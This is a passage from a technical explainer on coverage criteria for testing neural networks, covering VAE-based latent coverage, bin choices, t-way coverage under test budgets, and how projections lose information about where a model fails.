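CIFAR-10 can therefore have 11 axes or 63, so we can't treat the number of axes as the number of features in the images. Coverage also depends on the VAE. On random samples from each test set, the Two-Stage VAE gave the highest coverage and the β-TCVAEs the lowest, so a tester can't compare 60% under one VAE with 60% under another.

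Next, IDC discards codes that are implausibly close to or far from the centre of the Gaussian. In many dimensions, a draw lies near the centre only if all its coordinates are small, which is unlikely. The squared distance from the centre averages k in k dimensions, so most draws lie in a shell with a radius of about √k. The tester chooses how much of the probability the shell contains, and the chi distribution gives its inner and outer radii. For five dimensions and a probability of 0.9999, the radii are 0.25 and 5.22. All three remaining test images in the example fall within this shell.

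IDC also uses the shell to decide which combinations of bins count as targets. It excludes a combination if no point in it lies inside the shell. This removes combinations that are too extreme for a Gaussian, but not ones that are impossible for other reasons, such as correlated axes.

IDC then divides each axis into bins, with boundaries set from the standard Gaussian, unlike Byun and colleagues. With four bins, the boundaries are at −0.67, 0 and 0.67. They fit poorly because IDC bins the means, while a standard Gaussian describes the random draws, whose variance is the variance of the means plus the average σ². If the average σ² on an axis is 0.9, the means have a variance of only about 0.1. Assuming the means follow a bell curve, about 3% of inputs land in the two outer bins, which should hold half. Boundaries set from training data avoid this problem, but on a noise dimension they would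 divide images by meaningless differences.

The last step measures t-way coverage, which counts combinations of bins on t axes at a time. When t is 1, the simplest case, each bin on each axis is a target. The example VAE has five axes left after IDC drops five noise dimensions, and each axis has four bins, so there are 20 targets. The three images cover 11 of them, so the score is 55%.

### Do new features raise the score?

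The features of every dSprites image are known, so Dola and colleagues could check whether IDC responds to the variety of tests or only to their number. They started with images that had only some values of a feature, then added either images with a new value or about nine times as many images with no new value. They used three-way coverage with ten bins per axis.

For instance, when the suite contained the two smallest of the six sizes, median coverage was 60.6%. Adding about 12,000 images of a third size raised it to 70.9%, while adding about 221,000 more images of the original two sizes instead raised it to only 63.2%. Across the whole experiment, adding images with a new feature value raised coverage more than adding images with existing values in 585 of 750 comparisons.

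Rotation was the exception, which the researchers attribute to symmetry. A square turned by 90° is the same image, so many "new" rotations add nothing visible. A measure of image variety should behave this way. The experiment is good evidence that IDC can detect new features, but dSprites is the easiest case for it because five features vary freely and there is little else in the images.

### Disentanglement and its limits

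In the six-variable dSprites VAE, each useful axis tracked one feature. Such a representation is called disentangled, meaning that a latent variable responds to one feature and stays nearly constant when the others change. This makes a coverage grid easier to read, because an empty bin can then correspond to a missing size or position.

An ordinary VAE may not give each feature its own axis, even on very simple images. Burgess and colleagues trained one on pictures of a blurry dot that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. It spread these two features across four latent variables. In places, a small change in a variable made the dot jump, so neighbouring codes didn't always give similar images. With ten bins per axis, a grid over the four variables would need 10,000 cells, while a grid with one axis per feature would need 100.

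The researchers then trained a β-VAE, which multiplies the divergence term by a number β, usually greater than 1. With β at 150, the model represented the dot's position with two variables, one for each direction of movement. Each latent variable the model uses adds more to the loss than in a standard VAE, which discourages the model from spreading a feature over several. The stronger penalty can also leave too few variables in use. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) compared a standard VAE with a β-VAE, using ten latent variables. The β-VAE did better on data with five or six features, but worse on data with seven to ten.

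Tuning can't guarantee disentanglement from unlabelled images alone. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that for any set of independent latent variables, there are infinitely many ways to mix them that leave their overall distribution unchanged. For example, the latent variables might form a round two-dimensional Gaussian, with one axis for the thickness of a digit's strokes and the other for its slant. Rotating the Gaussian by 45° leaves it unchanged, and a decoder that reverses the rotation produces exactly the same images, but both axes now mix thickness with slant. There is no way to tell from the images which version is right, and as with tied PCA axes, the choice changes which images share a cell.

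The theorem does not rule out that a VAE's design happens to suit the data. To see how often this happens, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods and seven image collections, and scored each model against the true features. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices in training. They also found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels.

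They also found that as the penalty grew, most of the methods made the random draws less correlated, but the means generally became more correlated. This matters for coverage grids because both MCC and IDC use the means. The β-TCVAE and FactorVAE were among the methods tested, so choosing a VAE designed for independence doesn't ensure a grid with independent axes.

Dola and colleagues reply that IDC doesn't need disentangled or interpretable axes, because the bins cover the whole latent space and every feature must fall somewhere in it. They also trained each dSprites VAE ten times with different seeds, and the pattern of results did not change. Their argument works for a full grid, but t-way coverage measures only a few axes at once. If a VAE spreads each of three features over two axes, describing a combination of all three takes six axes, and a test suite can reach full three-way coverage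 without including that combination.

### What reconstruction leaves out

A VAE may also have no axis for a feature that matters. The divergence term limits how much information the latent variables can carry, so training favours the features that reduce reconstruction error most, which are usually those that change many pixels.

A 4 may have a nearly closed top, with a gap of only five dark pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a decoder that wrongly fills the gap adds about 5 to the squared error. Placing the whole digit one column too far left could make 50 pixels wrong and add 50. Reconstruction error therefore gives position ten times as much weight as the gap, although the gap is what distinguishes the 4 from a 9.

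Burgess and colleagues measured this order of priority on dSprites. They gave a simplified model the true features of each image and limited how much information it could pass to the decoder, gradually raising the limit from 0.5 to 25 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Below 5 nats, the model transmitted only the position of the shape. By 7.3 nats it also reproduced the size, but it didn't reproduce the shape itself until 15.4 nats or the rotation until 23.8.

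A VAE with a limit of 7.3 nats would thus provide axes for position and size, and every cell could contain both hearts and squares. If the network under test had to name the shape, the grid would omit the one feature that determines the right answer. The reconstructed images would still show white shapes in the right places, so a low average reconstruction error wouldn't rule out this omission.

The decoder fills in missing information with averages. *AVAE* (2020) gives the example of an edge whose exact position the latent code leaves uncertain. To minimise squared error, the decoder should set each pixel to its average over the possible positions, which blurs the edge. So when a reconstruction is blurred, images with different fine details may have nearly the same code.

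Reconstruction can also preserve irrelevant details, such as the colour of the sky in driving images. *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026) points out that reconstruction even encourages a model to represent noise. A coverage grid for driving images might then have several bins for different sky colours but none that separate an empty road from one with a person on it.

Some VAEs are designed to leave detail out of the latent code. *Variational Lossy Autoencoder* (Chen, Kingma and colleagues, 2016) describes one whose code keeps the overall structure of an image and leaves the texture to a second component that predicts pixels from their neighbours. Axes taken from that code could suit a test of digit recognition, where texture rarely matters. In a test of a network that inspects metal surfaces for fine scratches, they could put sound and damaged parts in the same cell.

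## How many axes and bins can a test budget support?

Since each test fills at most one cell, the size of a useful grid depends on how many tests the tester can run and label. Byun and Rayadurgam used eight axes with three bins per axis, which gives 6,561 cells. Byun and colleagues used seven axes with either five bins per axis (78,125 cells) or six (279,936 cells), and their test suites had at most 10,000 tests.

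Even if no two tests shared a cell, 10,000 tests could cover only 12.8% of the five-bin grid and 3.6% of the six-bin grid. Random tests do worse because some of them land in cells that are already full. If all N cells are equally likely, n random tests reach on average

expected coverage = 1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−n/N)

With as many tests as cells, this is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. For 10,000 tests, it gives:

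| Grid | Cells | Highest possible score | Expected score of random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bins, 8 axes | 6,561 | 100% | 78.2% |
| 5 bins, 7 axes | 78,125 | 12.8% | 12.0% |
| 6 bins, 7 axes | 279,936 | 3.6% | 3.5% |

On the two larger grids, a perfectly spread suite would score less than one percentage point higher than such a random sample. A high score there would therefore be little evidence that the tester chose the tests well, though a low score could still reveal a very repetitive suite.

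The last cells take the longest to fill. If all cells are equally likely, random testing needs about three tests per cell to reach 95% coverage and 4.6 to reach 99%. For 6,561 cells, that is roughly 19,700 and 30,200 tests, and filling every cell takes about 61,000 on average. Real inputs fill the grid more slowly because some cells are much more likely than others. If half the cells receive 90% of the inputs, running as many tests as there are cells will cover only 51% of the cells.

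A grid can also have too few cells. Byun and colleagues' selection program keeps a test only if it reaches a new cell, so on a grid of 6,561 cells it would have to stop well short of 10,000 tests. They regard stopping early as a sign that a criterion is too coarse. Selecting tests this way therefore requires more cells than tests, so a grid that suits it may be too large for a meaningful coverage score, which requires fewer cells than tests.

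### Counting a few axes at a time

Testers can keep more axes if they measure t-way coverage instead of trying to cover every cell. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines it as the proportion of valid t-way combinations that appear in a set of data. There are C(d,t) ways to choose t axes from d, and each choice has kᵗ combinations of bins, so

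number of targets = C(d,t) × kᵗ

Eight axes with three bins each give 28 × 9 = 252 pairs of bins and 56 × 27 = 1,512 triples, compared with 6,561 cells. Each test covers 28 pairs and 56 triples. If all bins are equally likely and the axes are independent, 50 random tests cover on average 99.7% of the pairs and 85% of the triples, but less than 0.8% of the cells.

The saving comes at the cost of interactions among more than t axes. Suppose a grid has three axes with two bins each: thin or thick strokes, left or right slant, and small or large size. Four digits are enough to cover all 12 pairs:

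- thin, left-leaning and small
- thin, right-leaning and large
- thick, left-leaning and large
- thick, right-leaning and small

The suite omits four of the eight three-way combinations. If the classifier fails only on digits that are thick, right-leaning and large, the suite reaches 100% pairwise coverage without triggering the failure.

Such testing rests on the assumption, stated in *TestifAI* (2026), that most failures need only a few interacting factors. The support for this comes from conventional software, where interactions between few parameters account for a majority of failures, according to *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023). But a software parameter is usually a setting that a programmer defined, while a VAE may spread one feature over several axes. A failure that involves few features can therefore still involve many axes.

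The guarantee therefore depends on what counts as a factor. *M³-Test* (2026) makes this point about models that answer questions about images, which it tests by altering both the image and the text. Suppose the image and the text each have four families of alteration, with three levels per family. If the tester treats the 12 image variants as one factor and the 12 text variants as another, two-way coverage requires all 144 combinations. If family and level are separate factors, no pair of factors has more than 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, so far fewer tests may be enough, but they no longer guarantee that every image variant appears with every text variant.

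The t-way formula also shows why the number of bins per axis affects the expected score more than the number of axes does. Each set of t axes forms a grid of kᵗ cells, and every test lands in one of them. Under the same ideal conditions, n random tests therefore cover about 1 − e^(−n/kᵗ) of the targets, however many axes there are.

Dola and colleagues used three-way coverage with 20 bins per axis, so each set of three axes has 8,000 combinations. For CIFAR-10 images and a VAE with 63 useful axes, the full grid would have about 10⁸¹ cells, while three-way coverage has at most 318 million combinations. Counting the combinations covered by 10,000 tests took about 30 seconds. The formula gives a score of 71% for 10,000 ideal random tests. With the VAEs that had the fewest axes, the full MNIST test set scored 59.3% and the Fashion-MNIST test set 57.0%. These lower scores suggest that the axes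 were dependent or their bins unevenly filled.

These scores also depend on the number of bins. Dola and colleagues first tried two-way coverage, but it levelled off too early. They then compared settings from 5 to 25 bins for three-way coverage and chose 20 because no test set scored above 80%, which left room to detect improvements. With ten bins, the formula gives over 99.9% for the same number of tests. So when a test set scores 59%, the missing two-fifths partly reflects the number of bins rather than a lack of variety in the tests.

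### Choosing the number of axes

Byun and colleagues explain that giving a VAE more latent variables allows finer distinctions between inputs, but the number of combinations grows exponentially. They suggest finding a practical upper limit on the number of variables through a binary search that minimises the VAE's loss. The tester can then reduce the number of axes to fit the budget, though this makes the grid less sensitive to finer features.

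At about three tests per cell, 10,000 tests support 11 axes with two bins each, seven with three, five with five, or three with ten. Using fewer bins can reduce the number of cells about as much as removing an axis. A grid with seven axes and five bins per axis shrinks to 15,625 cells if one axis is removed, and to 16,384 if each axis loses one bin. Wider bins merge inputs with similar values, whereas removing an axis merges all inputs that differ only along it, however far apart they are.

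Byun and colleagues used seven axes for handwritten digits, small colour photographs and driving scenes alike. They say they determined the settings empirically from their budget, and that the effect of changing them was beyond the study's scope. They call their upper limit on suite size arbitrary, and Byun and Rayadurgam say the same of their eight axes and three bins.

Dola and colleagues instead give a VAE more latent variables than it is likely to need and drop the unused ones after training. They took the initial number from VAEs that had performed best in earlier work, then also tried smaller numbers. For one type, the β-TCVAE, the initial number hardly affected how many variables remained in use. The count was the same whether they started with 6 or 16 for Fashion-MNIST, and with 32 or 64 for CIFAR-10. *TEASMA* (2023) describes the number of latent dimensions as a parameter of Dola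 and colleagues' method, but the tester sets it partly by choosing a type of VAE, because types differ so much in how many variables they use.

With PCA, a tester can instead set a threshold for explained variance, such as 90%, and keep enough axes to reach it. If each eigenvalue is half the previous one, four axes are enough. But a threshold can require far more axes than the test budget allows. In the DeepConcolic tutorial, three axes explained 16.6% of the variance in the largest layer. The weakest of the three explains at most a third of that, about 5.5%, and each later axis explains no more than the weakest does. Reaching 90% would therefore take at least 17 axes, which would give a grid of at least 131,072 cells even with only two bins per axis.

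A tester could also estimate the data's intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the manifold. One way is to count each input's neighbours within a small distance and again within twice that distance. On an evenly filled m-dimensional surface, doubling the distance multiplies the count by about 2ᵐ. If the count rises from 10 to 80, the estimate is three dimensions.

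Intrinsic dimension is a property of the data, not a recommended number of axes. A ring, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of one but needs two PCA axes. The estimate also does not account for the test budget. Data with an intrinsic dimension of 20 would need over a million cells at two bins per axis. Neither Byun and colleagues nor Dola and colleagues report using such an estimate to set the number of axes.

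### Equal widths or equal counts?

The choice of bin boundaries determines how likely each cell is, and the effect grows with the number of axes. Suppose there are seven independent axes with standard Gaussian scores, each divided into five bins at −1.8, −0.6, 0.6 and 1.8. The three inner bins are equally wide, and the outer two are open-ended. From lowest to highest, the bins hold about 3.6%, 24%, 45%, 24% and 3.6% of the inputs. The cell in the middle bin on all seven axes receives about 38 of every 10,000 inputs, while a cell in an outer bin on all seven receives about one in 13 billion.

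Equal-count bins would make all 78,125 cells equally likely in this example. This gives a suite of ordinary inputs the best chance of filling the grid, but it hides rare inputs. The top bin on each axis starts at 0.84 and holds 20% of the inputs, so an input scoring 3.5 shares it with one scoring 0.9. Only about one in 860 inputs in that bin scores above 3.5, so a program that keeps the first input it finds there will almost certainly keep an ordinary one.

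Equal-width bins separate rare inputs better, and the open-ended intervals that Berthier and colleagues add separate them better still. Most of the adversarial examples their tool found (slightly altered images that the network labelled differently from the originals) came from runs that included those intervals. The disadvantage is that a test suite can lose much of its score for missing cells that almost no realistic input reaches.

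Equal-width bins are also sensitive to outliers. If nearly all training scores lie between −3 and 3 but one odd image scores 12, five equal-width bins have boundaries at 0, 3, 6 and 9, and almost every input falls into the lowest two. Adding that one image would barely move the boundaries of equal-count bins.

### Is the score comparable after a refit?

Refitting the projection with new data or a different random seed can change the score of an unchanged test suite. For example, a grid with two axes, each split at zero, has four cells. Tests at (3, 1), (1, 3), (−3, −1) and (−1, −3) fill two of them, so the score is 50%. If the axes turn by 45°, each test lands in its own cell and the score becomes 100%. PCA allows this kind of rotation when eigenvalues are tied.

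A refit may also reverse a PCA axis, but this is harmless if the cell boundaries reverse with it, because only the cell labels change. Swapping two axes is harmless if the tester keeps both. If the budget allows only one of them, a small change in the data may determine which one the grid includes.

Retraining a VAE may change even the number of axes. In Dola and colleagues' 15-axis VAE for Fashion-MNIST, one variable is almost exactly at the threshold below which it would count as unused. If retraining pushed it just below, the number of possible three-way combinations would fall from 3.64 million to 2.91 million, even with the same images and test suite.

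The best evidence on retraining comes from Dola and colleagues' dSprites experiment, in which they trained each VAE ten times. Before coverage levelled off, the quartiles of the scores for suites with new feature values barely overlapped with those for larger suites without them, so retraining mostly didn't change which kind of suite scored higher. A single suite's score may still vary between trainings, and a difference of two or three points between scores from separately trained VAEs could come from the seed alone.

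For their other experiments, they trained each VAE only once. When they compared types of VAE, they repeated the measurement 20 times, each time with a new sample of tests but the same trained VAEs. Their finding that Two-Stage VAEs give higher coverage is therefore well supported for those trained models, but less so for the type in general.

The safest way to compare two suites is to keep the projection and the bin boundaries fixed. To check whether the data a network receives in use differ from its training data, Berthier and colleagues keep the features and intervals and recalculate only the probabilities. If a refit is unavoidable, the tester can rescore the old suite on the new grid, so that a change in the grid isn't mistaken for a change in the tests. Training several VAEs with different seeds and reporting the range of scores would show how much a change in the grid alone affects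 the score.

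## What information is lost, and how can the loss be measured?

Using the same projection makes two scores comparable, but that projection may still discard whatever determines where the model fails. Information can disappear in the feature vector, the projection or the binning.

Representation loss occurs when the network gives different inputs the same feature vector. Suppose a digit classifier produces identical activations for an oddly written 4 and an ordinary 9, and labels both as 9. The label is wrong for the 4, but no grid built from those activations can separate the error from the correct result. Features from the tested network can therefore determine its answer without determining whether that answer is correct.

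Projection loss occurs when inputs with different feature vectors get the same scores because they differ only in directions that the projection drops. A VAE's encoder maps the image directly to a few numbers, so representation loss and projection loss happen in a single step.

Binning loss occurs when inputs with different scores share a cell. Berthier and colleagues acknowledge both projection loss and binning loss in their own method. Their feature extraction is an approximation, and because their intervals are discrete, their coverage scores don't change when a generated input moves closer to an uncovered interval without reaching it.

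### Why later steps can't restore what is lost

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a model fails on a share p of inputs, the uncertainty about whether it will fail on a random one is the entropy

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when half of the inputs fail and about 0.08 bits when 1% do. Let F stand for whether the model fails, X for the input, Z for its feature vector, S for its scores on the kept axes and C for its cell. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, then gives

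I(F; X) ≥ I(F; Z) ≥ I(F; S) ≥ I(F; C)

where I(F; X) is the mutual information between failure and the input, and so on down the chain. The theorem applies because each step uses only the output of the step before. It also holds if a step adds random noise, as when a VAE samples its latent variables.

The drop at each step is a conditional mutual information. For the projection it is I(F; Z | S), the information about failure F that the full feature vector Z adds when the scores S are already known. Narrower bins and better-placed boundaries can't recover this information, because they use only the scores.

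The inequality shows which way the information changes but not by how much. The size of the loss depends on how the dropped directions relate to the failures. For example, if a model fails only on thick strokes, one thickness score can keep all the information about failure while discarding hundreds of other numbers.

### A grid that keeps 98% of the variance and none of the failure

Suppose each input has three independent Gaussian features with mean 0 and standard deviations 3, 2 and 0.5. The model fails exactly when feature 3 exceeds 1.5, which is three standard deviations above its mean and happens for 0.135% of inputs.

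The three features have variances of 9, 4 and 0.25. PCA with two axes keeps features 1 and 2, so the explained variance is 13/13.25, or 98.1%. The tester cuts each axis into ten equal-count bins, which gives 100 cells.

Because feature 3 is independent of the other two, its distribution is the same in every cell, and so is the failure rate, 0.135%. If the tester runs one random test in each cell, coverage reaches 100%, but the chance that every test passes is 0.99865¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A random sample of 100 tests chosen without a grid has the same chance of missing the failure. Cutting each axis into 100 bins would produce 10,000 cells, each with the same 0.135% failure rate.

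The entropy of failure is 0.0148 bits. The three features determine exactly when the model fails, so they contain all of this information, but the two scores contain none of it.

If features 1 and 3 have a correlation of 0.8, PCA tilts axis 1 slightly towards feature 3, and the explained variance rises to 99.3%. The ten cells at the high end of axis 1 now have an average failure rate of about 1.3%, while the other 90 have almost no failures. One test per cell still misses the failure 87% of the time, because the expected number of failing tests hasn't changed. But a tester who suspects that failures occur at high values on axis 1 can now use the grid to target them. Running all 100 tests in those ten cells would find the failure 74% of the time.

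Standardising the original, independent features gives all three the same variance, so chance correlations in the training sample determine which directions PCA keeps. The explained variance drops to about 67%, but averaged over many samples, the two axes retain two-thirds of the variance of feature 3, roughly as strong a link as in the correlated case. A tester who chose between the two versions by explained variance would pick the unstandardised one, which loses all information about the failure.

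The remaining option is to keep a third axis. With ten equal-count bins on each axis, the grid has 1,000 cells. The top bin on axis 3 starts at 0.64, so 100 cells have a failure rate of 1.35% and the other 900 have a rate of zero. One test per cell now misses the failure 26% of the time, the same as 1,000 random tests chosen without a grid, so all the improvement comes from running ten times as many tests.

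Bins of equal width on axis 3 do much better. If they are 0.3 wide and the two outer ones are open-ended, the top bin starts at 1.2, and 16.5% of the inputs in it fail. A tester who runs one test in each of the 100 cells that use this bin is almost certain to find a failure. These cells are hard to fill, though, because each receives only about one input in 12,200.

| Grid | Tests, one per cell | Explained variance | Failure information kept by the cell | Chance of missing the failure |
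|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two axes, independent features | 100 | 98.1% | 0% | 87% |
| Two axes, features 1 and 3 correlated | 100 | 99.3% | 29% | 87% |
| Three axes, equal-count bins | 1,000 | 100% | 30% | 26% |
| Three axes, equal-width bins on axis 3 | 1,000 | 100% | 64% | under 0.001% |

In the last two rows the projection loses nothing, so the missing 70% and 36% are binning loss.

### Explained variance and reconstruction error

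As in the invented example, low-variance directions in real data can be more useful for classification than high-variance ones. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, applied PCA to the pixels of TinyImagenet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. They then trained and tested a classifier on images projected onto different sets of directions. The classifier reached 45% accuracy with the leading directions, which explained 90% of the variance, and 55% with the trailing directions, which explained only 20%. Much of the variance in a photograph comes from large areas of colour and brightness that contribute little to recognising the object.

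The mismatch was worse for higher-resolution photographs and for finer classes. For images without a background, the best directions for reconstruction and for classification were largely the same, even when the number kept was only 20% of the number of pixels. Handwritten digits have no background, but 20% of an MNIST image's 784 pixels is still about 157 axes, many more than a coverage grid can use. These experiments measure information about an image's class, but a model's failures may depend on something else, such as brightness, which the leading directions could preserve well.

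For PCA, the mean squared reconstruction error equals the variance that PCA drops (0.25 in the invented example), so it gives no information beyond the explained variance.

The errors of individual inputs are more informative than the average. Every failing input in the example has a squared error above 2.25, more than nine times the mean. If a tester listed all inputs with errors that large, about half would be failures, and the other half would have a feature 3 below −1.5. This works because PCA dropped only one feature. If it had dropped 500 independent features of the same variance, the errors would average 125 with a standard deviation of about 8, so an extra 2 from one unusual feature would not stand out.

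Autoencoders can also lose useful features, and reconstruction error may not reveal the loss. Balestriero and LeCun found that autoencoders with the same reconstruction error could produce codes whose accuracy on a ten-class photograph task ranged from 50% to almost 90%. They also found that deep autoencoders learned the high-variance directions first and the ones most useful for recognition last. A tester who stops training when the reconstructions look good may therefore get axes that lack the useful features.

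### Distances and the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

Another approach is to compare the distance between each pair of inputs before and after projection. The usual summary is stress, which adds up the squared differences between the original and projected distances. Normalised stress divides this total by the sum of the squared original distances.

Normalised stress changes with the scale of the projection, a flaw that *"Normalized Stress" is Not Normalized* (2024) describes and corrects. If a projection reproduces every distance exactly, its stress is 0. Doubling all the projected coordinates raises the stress to 1, although the arrangement is the same. In a coverage grid with boundaries set from the training data, every input would stay in the same cell after the doubling. The scale-normalised version, which finds the best scale before comparing distances, is therefore the better choice for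 testers who use stress. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) points out that even such corrected measures help to compare projections but reveal little about a single one, because a stress of 0.2 has no clear meaning on its own.

A mathematical result about distances might seem to promise that projection is safe. Larsen and Nelson (2016), in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma*, state the lemma for any set of n points and any error ε between 0 and ½. It guarantees a map into

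m = O(ε⁻² log n)

dimensions that keeps every squared distance between 1 − ε and 1 + ε times its original value. The O means "up to a constant factor". The number of original dimensions doesn't appear in the formula, and a suitably scaled random linear projection can achieve the guarantee.

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma does not guarantee that a projection to two dimensions approximately preserves distances. A common version of its bound is m = 8 ln(n)/ε², where m is the number of dimensions, n the number of inputs and ε the allowed error. For 10,000 inputs and an error of 20%, it gives 1,842 dimensions. With m set to 2, ε is about 6, far outside the range the lemma covers. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) presents 1,842 dimensions as the minimum for a dataset of 10,000 points. This misreads the bound, which gives a sufficient number of dimensions, and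 a particular dataset may need far fewer.

Some sets of points need many dimensions to preserve their pairwise distances within a relative error ε. Larsen and Nelson proved this for all maps, linear or not, so the limit also applies to autoencoders. Jain (2026), in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma*, proved that, for n points in d dimensions, the number needed in the worst case is, up to a constant factor, the smallest of d, n − 1 and log(2 + ε²n)/ε². But inputs that already lie on a plane fit into two dimensions without error. The lemma therefore can't determine how much a two-axis grid distorts a particular dataset, and the tester has to measure the distortion on the actual data.

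Projecting points onto a plane can greatly distort the distances between them. In a space with enough dimensions, 10,000 points can all be the same distance apart. On a plane, points that are at least 1 apart each need some area of their own, so the width of the set grows with the square root of the number of points. For 10,000 points, the largest distance must be at least roughly 100 times the smallest.

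A projection can preserve distances well on average and still hide a failure. In the three-feature example, projection reduces the mean squared distance between two inputs only from 26.5 to 26. But it maps a failing input and a typical one to the same point if they have the same values on features 1 and 2, even though they were at least 1.5 apart before.

### Trustworthiness and continuity

A coverage grid needs the projection to keep similar inputs together and different ones apart, but not to preserve exact distances. Trustworthiness and continuity measure how well it does this by comparing each input's k nearest neighbours before and after projection. Trustworthiness penalises false neighbours, which are among the k nearest after projection but weren't before. Continuity penalises missing neighbours, which were among the k nearest before projection but not after.

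The formula for trustworthiness, as *Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise* gives it, is

trustworthiness = 1 − 2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (r(i, j) − k)

where n is the number of inputs, j runs over the false neighbours of input i, and r(i, j) is the rank of j among i's neighbours in the original space. With k = 10, a false neighbour that was originally the 11th nearest adds 1 to the sum, and one that was the 500th nearest adds 490. Continuity has the same formula with the two spaces exchanged.

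For a tester, false neighbours are the worse error because they put dissimilar inputs in one cell, where a failure can go untested. Missing neighbours scatter similar inputs over several cells, which wastes tests and inflates the score. Kaski, Nikkilä and colleagues (2003), in *Trustworthiness and metrics in visualizing similarity of gene expression*, also consider false neighbours worse, but for a different reason. They were drawing maps for researchers to explore, and a false neighbour misleads the researcher, while a missing one only hides a possible discovery. They compare the two errors to precision and recall in information retrieval.

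Both scores make a projection look better than it is. Kaski and colleagues estimate that randomly chosen neighbours score about 0.5, so the useful range starts there. Suppose 1,000 inputs each have ten neighbours in the projection, and one of each ten ranked 500th by distance before projection. A tenth of all the neighbours are then essentially unrelated inputs, but trustworthiness is still 0.95.

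Rare failures barely affect the average trustworthiness score. In the invented example, failing inputs make up 0.135% of the data. With n inputs, each input's neighbourhood can add at most 1/n to the total penalty, so even if the projection gave every failing input the worst possible neighbours, those neighbourhoods would lower the score by at most 0.00135. Trustworthiness scores for individual inputs are more useful. Kaski and colleagues set aside the least trustworthy items for separate analysis, and a tester could do the same with the inputs whose grid positions are least reliable.

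The result also depends on k, the neighbourhood size. *Multidimensional scaling informed by F-statistic*, a study of microbiome data, uses neighbourhoods of about 8% of the data to measure local structure and about 75% to measure global structure. A tester could instead set k to the number of inputs expected in a cell, which is 1% of the inputs on a grid of 100 equally likely cells.

Machado, Behrisch and Telea (2025) showed in *Necessary but not Sufficient* that high quality scores don't guarantee a good projection. They trained a neural network to rearrange a two-dimensional projection while keeping a chosen quality score high. Starting from a good t-SNE projection of motion-sensor recordings, they produced plots in which points had collapsed into a corner and the classes overlapped. The target scores fell by only 0.02 for trustworthiness and 0.01 for continuity.

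Jaccard similarity was less misleading. It is the number of neighbours that appear in both the original and projected sets, divided by the number that appear in at least one. In an example from the slides of Telea (2025), *what is a good projection*, the altered projection had a trustworthiness of 0.98 and a continuity of 0.97, but its Jaccard similarity was only 0.13, compared with 0.37 for the original projection. A low trustworthiness score is a good reason to reject a projection, but a high one is only weak evidence in its favour.

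### How badly do two-dimensional projections distort real data?

Some of the most detailed measurements of this loss come from biology, where researchers routinely reduce the activity of thousands of genes in each biological cell to a point on a two-dimensional plot. They often use PCA to reduce the data to about 50 dimensions, then t-SNE or UMAP, a similar non-linear method, to reach two. Chari and Pachter compared the plots with the original gene data for several collections of mouse cells.

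The first test compared each biological cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after reduction. The average Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the Jaccard similarity, was consistently above 0.7. At a distance of 0.7, the two sets of 30 would share about 14 members. A 50-dimensional PCA kept more dimensions but also lost many neighbours, particularly in the larger collections.

Another test used groups of three to eight biological cells that were all about equally far apart. The distances were small in some groups and large in others, but on the plots both kinds of group were equally spread out. Within groups, the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest rose between 4-fold and 200-fold. Higher-dimensional PCA mostly preserved this ratio, so the distortion came largely from the final reduction to two dimensions.

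To show how little the shape of a t-SNE or UMAP plot means, Chari and Pachter also trained an autoencoder to arrange the data in the outline of an elephant. By their measures, the elephant plot preserved distances within and between cell types about as well as the t-SNE and UMAP plots did.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but rejected the conclusion, because both measures depend on distances. They added a test of whether a point's ten nearest neighbours on the plot belong to its own cell type, and another of whether they are its original neighbours:

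| Projection to two dimensions | Accuracy of cell type from neighbours | Original neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|
| t-SNE and UMAP | over 90% | 15–40% |
| PCA and the elephant | under 62% | under 5% |

t-SNE and UMAP replaced most of each point's neighbours, but usually with others of the same type. The type labels came from clustering the same data, which could favour methods that draw clear clusters. However, simulated data with known types led to the same conclusion.

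The dispute is mainly about whether the plots help researchers form hypotheses. Both groups agree that two-dimensional plots distort distances, and Lause and colleagues advise against using them for quantitative analysis. Counting occupied cells is a quantitative analysis, and non-linear methods complicate it further because they can exaggerate the separation between clusters. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists this among their known problems. On a grid with equal-width bins, the wider gaps would appear as empty cells that don't correspond to any missing kind of input.

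The PCA figures are more directly relevant to coverage grids, and they are poor. They may not transfer exactly to neural-network features, because gene measurements are noisy and a classifier's later layers tend to separate its classes. A coarse grid is also less demanding than a test of ten neighbours. With 10,000 inputs in 100 cells, an input shares its cell with about 99 others, and losing the ten nearest does little harm if their replacements behave similarly under test.

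Researchers also disagree about what a projection should preserve. *Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise* argues that a projection should be compared with the underlying signal rather than with the noisy data, because reproducing noise should not count in its favour. For a tester, the signal is whatever affects whether the model fails. A projection could lose most of each point's neighbours and still be suitable if the lost differences never change whether the model is right.

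### Measuring the loss of failure information directly

None of these measures uses the model's failures, but the data processing inequality suggests a test that does. A tester would run the model on a large set of labelled inputs and record whether it fails on each. The tester would use part of this set to train three predictors of failure, one from the full feature vector, one from the scores on the kept axes and one from the cell alone. The cell predictor can be a simple table of each cell's failure rate.

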